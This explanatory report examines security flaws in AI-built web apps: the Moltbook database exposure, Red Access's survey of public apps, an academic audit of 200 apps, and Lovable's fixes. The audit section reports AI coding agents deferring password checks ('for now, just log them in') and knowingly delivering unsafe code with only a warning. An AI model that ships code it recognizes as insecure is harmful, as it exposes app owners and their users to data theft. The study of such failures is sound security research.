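Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, programs that act on their owners' behalf. It became famous within days in January 2026. Its founder said he had not written a single line of its code.

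According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the company's researchers found the address and public key of Moltbook's Supabase database in the site's client-side code within minutes. This exposure would have been harmless if the database had used row-level security. But when the researchers requested a few agents' records, the database returned the agents' secret tokens instead of the empty result or error it should have returned.

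The database held 1.5 million such tokens, and anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent. Wiz also counted about 35,000 exposed email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained OpenAI keys. The researchers showed that strangers could also change the data by rewriting a live post, which seems inconsistent with Wiz's description of the review as "non-intrusive".

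The number of tokens overstates how many people were at risk, since only about 17,000 humans owned the 1.5 million agents. The number of email addresses is harder to reconcile with Wiz's lists of more than 17,000 owners and 29,631 people who had signed up for a planned product, which total over 46,000. Perhaps some people were on both lists, or some owners had given no address.

Moltbook's maintainer needed four rounds of repairs. Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on January 31. The maintainer had secured three tables by 23:29 and four more by 00:13. At 00:31 the researchers found that they could still edit posts, which he blocked at 00:44. At 00:50 they found three more open tables, including the one with the product sign-ups, and he had closed them by 01:00.

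The whole repair took less than three hours, but each round closed only what the researchers had just pointed out. Wiz traced the exposure to "a single Supabase configuration setting", yet the maintainer had to find its effects table by table. Blocking all access first and then allowing exceptions would have closed the forgotten tables too.

Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same flaw independently. If two outsiders found it within days of the site becoming popular, others may have found it too and told no one. Wiz did not say whether anyone had checked for earlier intruders.

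Wiz compared the Moltbook case with the Base44 login bypass, but Moltbook's flaw was in the app itself, since Supabase's servers only followed the app's settings. The case confirms that an open database can do serious damage, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

### Red Access's search for public apps

Red Access, an Israeli security company, ran a much broader survey in May 2026, searching Google and Bing for apps on the domains of Lovable, Base44, Replit (another AI app builder) and Netlify, a hosting company. The Hacker News (2026) published Red Access's own account, which ends with an advertisement for its product. The company found more than 380,000 publicly accessible "assets". Roughly 5,000 looked corporate, and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data.

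News reports described the 5,000 apps differently. Axios reported in *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* that all of them contained sensitive corporate data. WIRED, as quoted in Slashdot's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data*, said they had virtually no security and reported that around 40% exposed sensitive data. Those roughly 2,000 apps are 40% of the ones Red Access had already singled out, and about half of one percent of everything it found.

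Neither percentage measures how often people expose data by mistake, because private apps don't show up in such a search and many of the 380,000 assets were presumably meant for the public. Red Access also missed apps on their owners' own domains. The survey is better read as setting a minimum of about 2,000 apps that appeared to expose sensitive data and could be found with an ordinary search engine.

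Even that minimum depends on whether the data was real. Axios confirmed that several apps were exposed, including one with a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and one listing a health company's clinical trials. WIRED could not be certain that the data in the apps it looked at was genuine, according to PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* (2026). Test apps often contain invented records, and Wix argued that two of the examples WIRED had sent it looked like test apps. Red Access contacted the apparent owners of a few dozen apps, who confirmed that they had exposed data. These confirmations are good evidence that the problem exists, but they don't cover most of the 2,000 apps.

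The app builders objected to the survey on two grounds. One was that they couldn't investigate it. Lovable told Axios that the report it received included no web addresses, Base44 accused Red Access of deliberately withholding them, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, complained that Replit had only 24 hours before Red Access went to the press. Red Access disputed part of this, and showed WIRED anonymized messages in which Base44 users thanked it for warning them. The messages suggest that Red Access had told some app owners, but they don't show that it gave Base44 a list.

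The builders also argued that a public app is not a breach. Masad said it was "expected behavior" that public apps can be reached, and Base44's spokesperson, Blake Brodie, compared them to public web pages. They are right as far as the servers are concerned, because Red Access had not broken through any protection, and a builder can't tell from a visit to a web page whether the page's owner wanted visitors.

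Brodie also said that turning off Base44's access controls was "a deliberate, straightforward action", according to PPC Land. But Base44's default in July 2025 was public, so someone who never opened the settings page could have a public app without turning anything off. Customers on the free plan still can't choose any other setting. Red Access's researchers told Axios that some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed the setting.

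Dor Zvi, who runs Red Access, compared the situation to what happened years ago with Amazon's S3 storage service. Companies including Verizon left private files on it open to the public, and many security specialists partly blamed Amazon's confusing settings. The comparison fits well, given Base44's misleading "private" label in 2025.

### An audit of 200 apps

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) provide the best evidence of how common flaws are in apps built with AI, because they chose which apps to examine before knowing whether any had flaws.

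The researchers started with 74,800 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, that contained traces of Lovable or of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. After removing tutorials, tiny projects and the like, they kept those in which AI had made the first saved change, at least 90% of all saved changes and at least 90% of the lines of code. This left 9,041 apps, including 984 web apps that were running on the public internet. The researchers picked 200 of those 984 at random.

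Two AI coding tools each searched every app for flaws twice, with different sets of security instructions, and together produced 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates left 2,125 candidates. Another AI agent then traced whether an attacker could exploit each one, sending harmless test requests to the live apps. Two of the researchers separately reviewed the 1,287 that remained after this check. They counted a flaw only if both judged it exploitable, which left 1,186.

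Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw. With a random sample of this size, the true share among the 984 is probably within about four percentage points of 91%. The researchers rated two-thirds of the flaws as high or critical in severity. They found broken access control, the category that includes the missing salary rule in Ines's app, in 64% of the apps. They found injection flaws, which let an attacker insert commands into an app through text it accepts from users, in 54%.

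More than half of the flaws broke a security rule that the customer's request had not mentioned, such as checking permissions on the server. Others came from work the AI had put off. In one app, the AI had left a note in the login code to add password checking later and "for now, just log them in". Nobody added it, so anyone who typed a registered user's email address could log in as that user.

To check whether their method missed flaws, Deng and colleagues also had two outside security researchers examine 20 projects without seeing the results. The researchers found nothing new, which suggests the method missed few flaws, but both they and the AI tools could still have judged some flaws too harshly.

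The 91% is compatible with Wiz's much lower 20%. Deng and colleagues could read each app's source code, so they could see flaws that an outsider might never find, and they counted minor flaws as well as "material" ones. Their apps also differed from Wiz's, because all had public code on GitHub, where few companies would put an internal personnel app, and none was chosen for having been built with Base44. Their main results, however, held for the Lovable and Claude Code projects separately.

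The study can't show whether AI made the apps less secure, because the researchers did not audit a matching set written by people. They found broken access control in 64% of the apps they audited, and they also printed a figure of under 4% from OWASP, a nonprofit that tracks web security. But they warned against comparing the two directly, since OWASP's data covers different kinds of apps and comes from different methods. A fair comparison would put apps written by human beginners for similar purposes through the same audit.

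### Whether the remedies at Lovable worked

After Wiz took its findings to Lovable, Lovable revised its system prompt, the instructions its AI receives with every request, so that the AI would treat secrets in client-side code as a danger. It also published a security guide for its customers. On April 22, 2026, Google Cloud announced that Wiz's scanner would run inside Lovable from May (deSouza, 2026, *Next '26*).

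Changing the instructions given to an AI agent is promising because it helps people who would never read a guide. Deng and colleagues tested different instructions on 70 of the flaws they had found. They restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an AI agent to do the same job again. With a short request like one a beginner might write, the agent recreated the flaw in 25.7% of attempts. The rate fell to 11.0% when they added that the code should be ready for production, and to 11.9% when they used a reusable set of security instructions.

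Asking the agent to review its own work barely helped, and a more detailed, technical request raised the rate to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed it too literally. The strongest of the three OpenAI models tested did no better than the middle one. In about a fifth of the failed attempts, the agent recognized the danger but still delivered the unsafe code, often with a warning. Better instructions can prevent many flaws, but the experiment did not test Lovable's new prompt.

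Wiz's scanner reaches fewer people than the prompt does. *Build Fast, Build Secure*, published by Wiz, presented the scanner as a way for organizations that already use Wiz to apply their existing rules in Lovable. It looks for unsafe software packages and risky code, including exposed keys. According to Lovable's documentation, Lovable's own automatic check covers the database rules and now flags rules that let everyone in as well as missing ones, which addresses Palmer's complaint at least for the obvious cases.

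Lovable runs an automatic check before an app goes public, but the owner can publish anyway, even with critical problems, unless an administrator has blocked this. The block is on by default in new workspaces for large businesses. The automatic check doesn't cover keys in the code or weak permission checks, so someone has to start or schedule a deeper scan to find those. Scanning the code also can't show whether Ines meant her app to be public.

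There is little evidence so far that any of this has reduced the number of flawed apps. The one result Lovable (2026) reported in June was that a feature for remembering customers' earlier decisions had cut "ignored findings" by about 20%. This means customers dismissed fewer warnings, perhaps because Lovable stopped repeating irrelevant ones, but it doesn't show that their apps had fewer flaws. Wiz gave no figures on flaws when it launched its scanner.

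Any improvement would also be hard to credit to Wiz. In August 2025, before Wiz published its study, Lovable launched its own upgraded scanner, described in AlternativeTo's *Lovable launches Security Checker 2.0 with real-time AI risk detection*. The AI models that write the apps have also changed since then. Red Access found exposed Lovable apps in May 2026, but some may predate these changes.

Lovable automatically checks apps before they are published, so it could run the same check on each month's new apps and report how many fail. To measure the effect of the prompt alone, it could have the same model build apps from the same descriptions with the old prompt and the new one.
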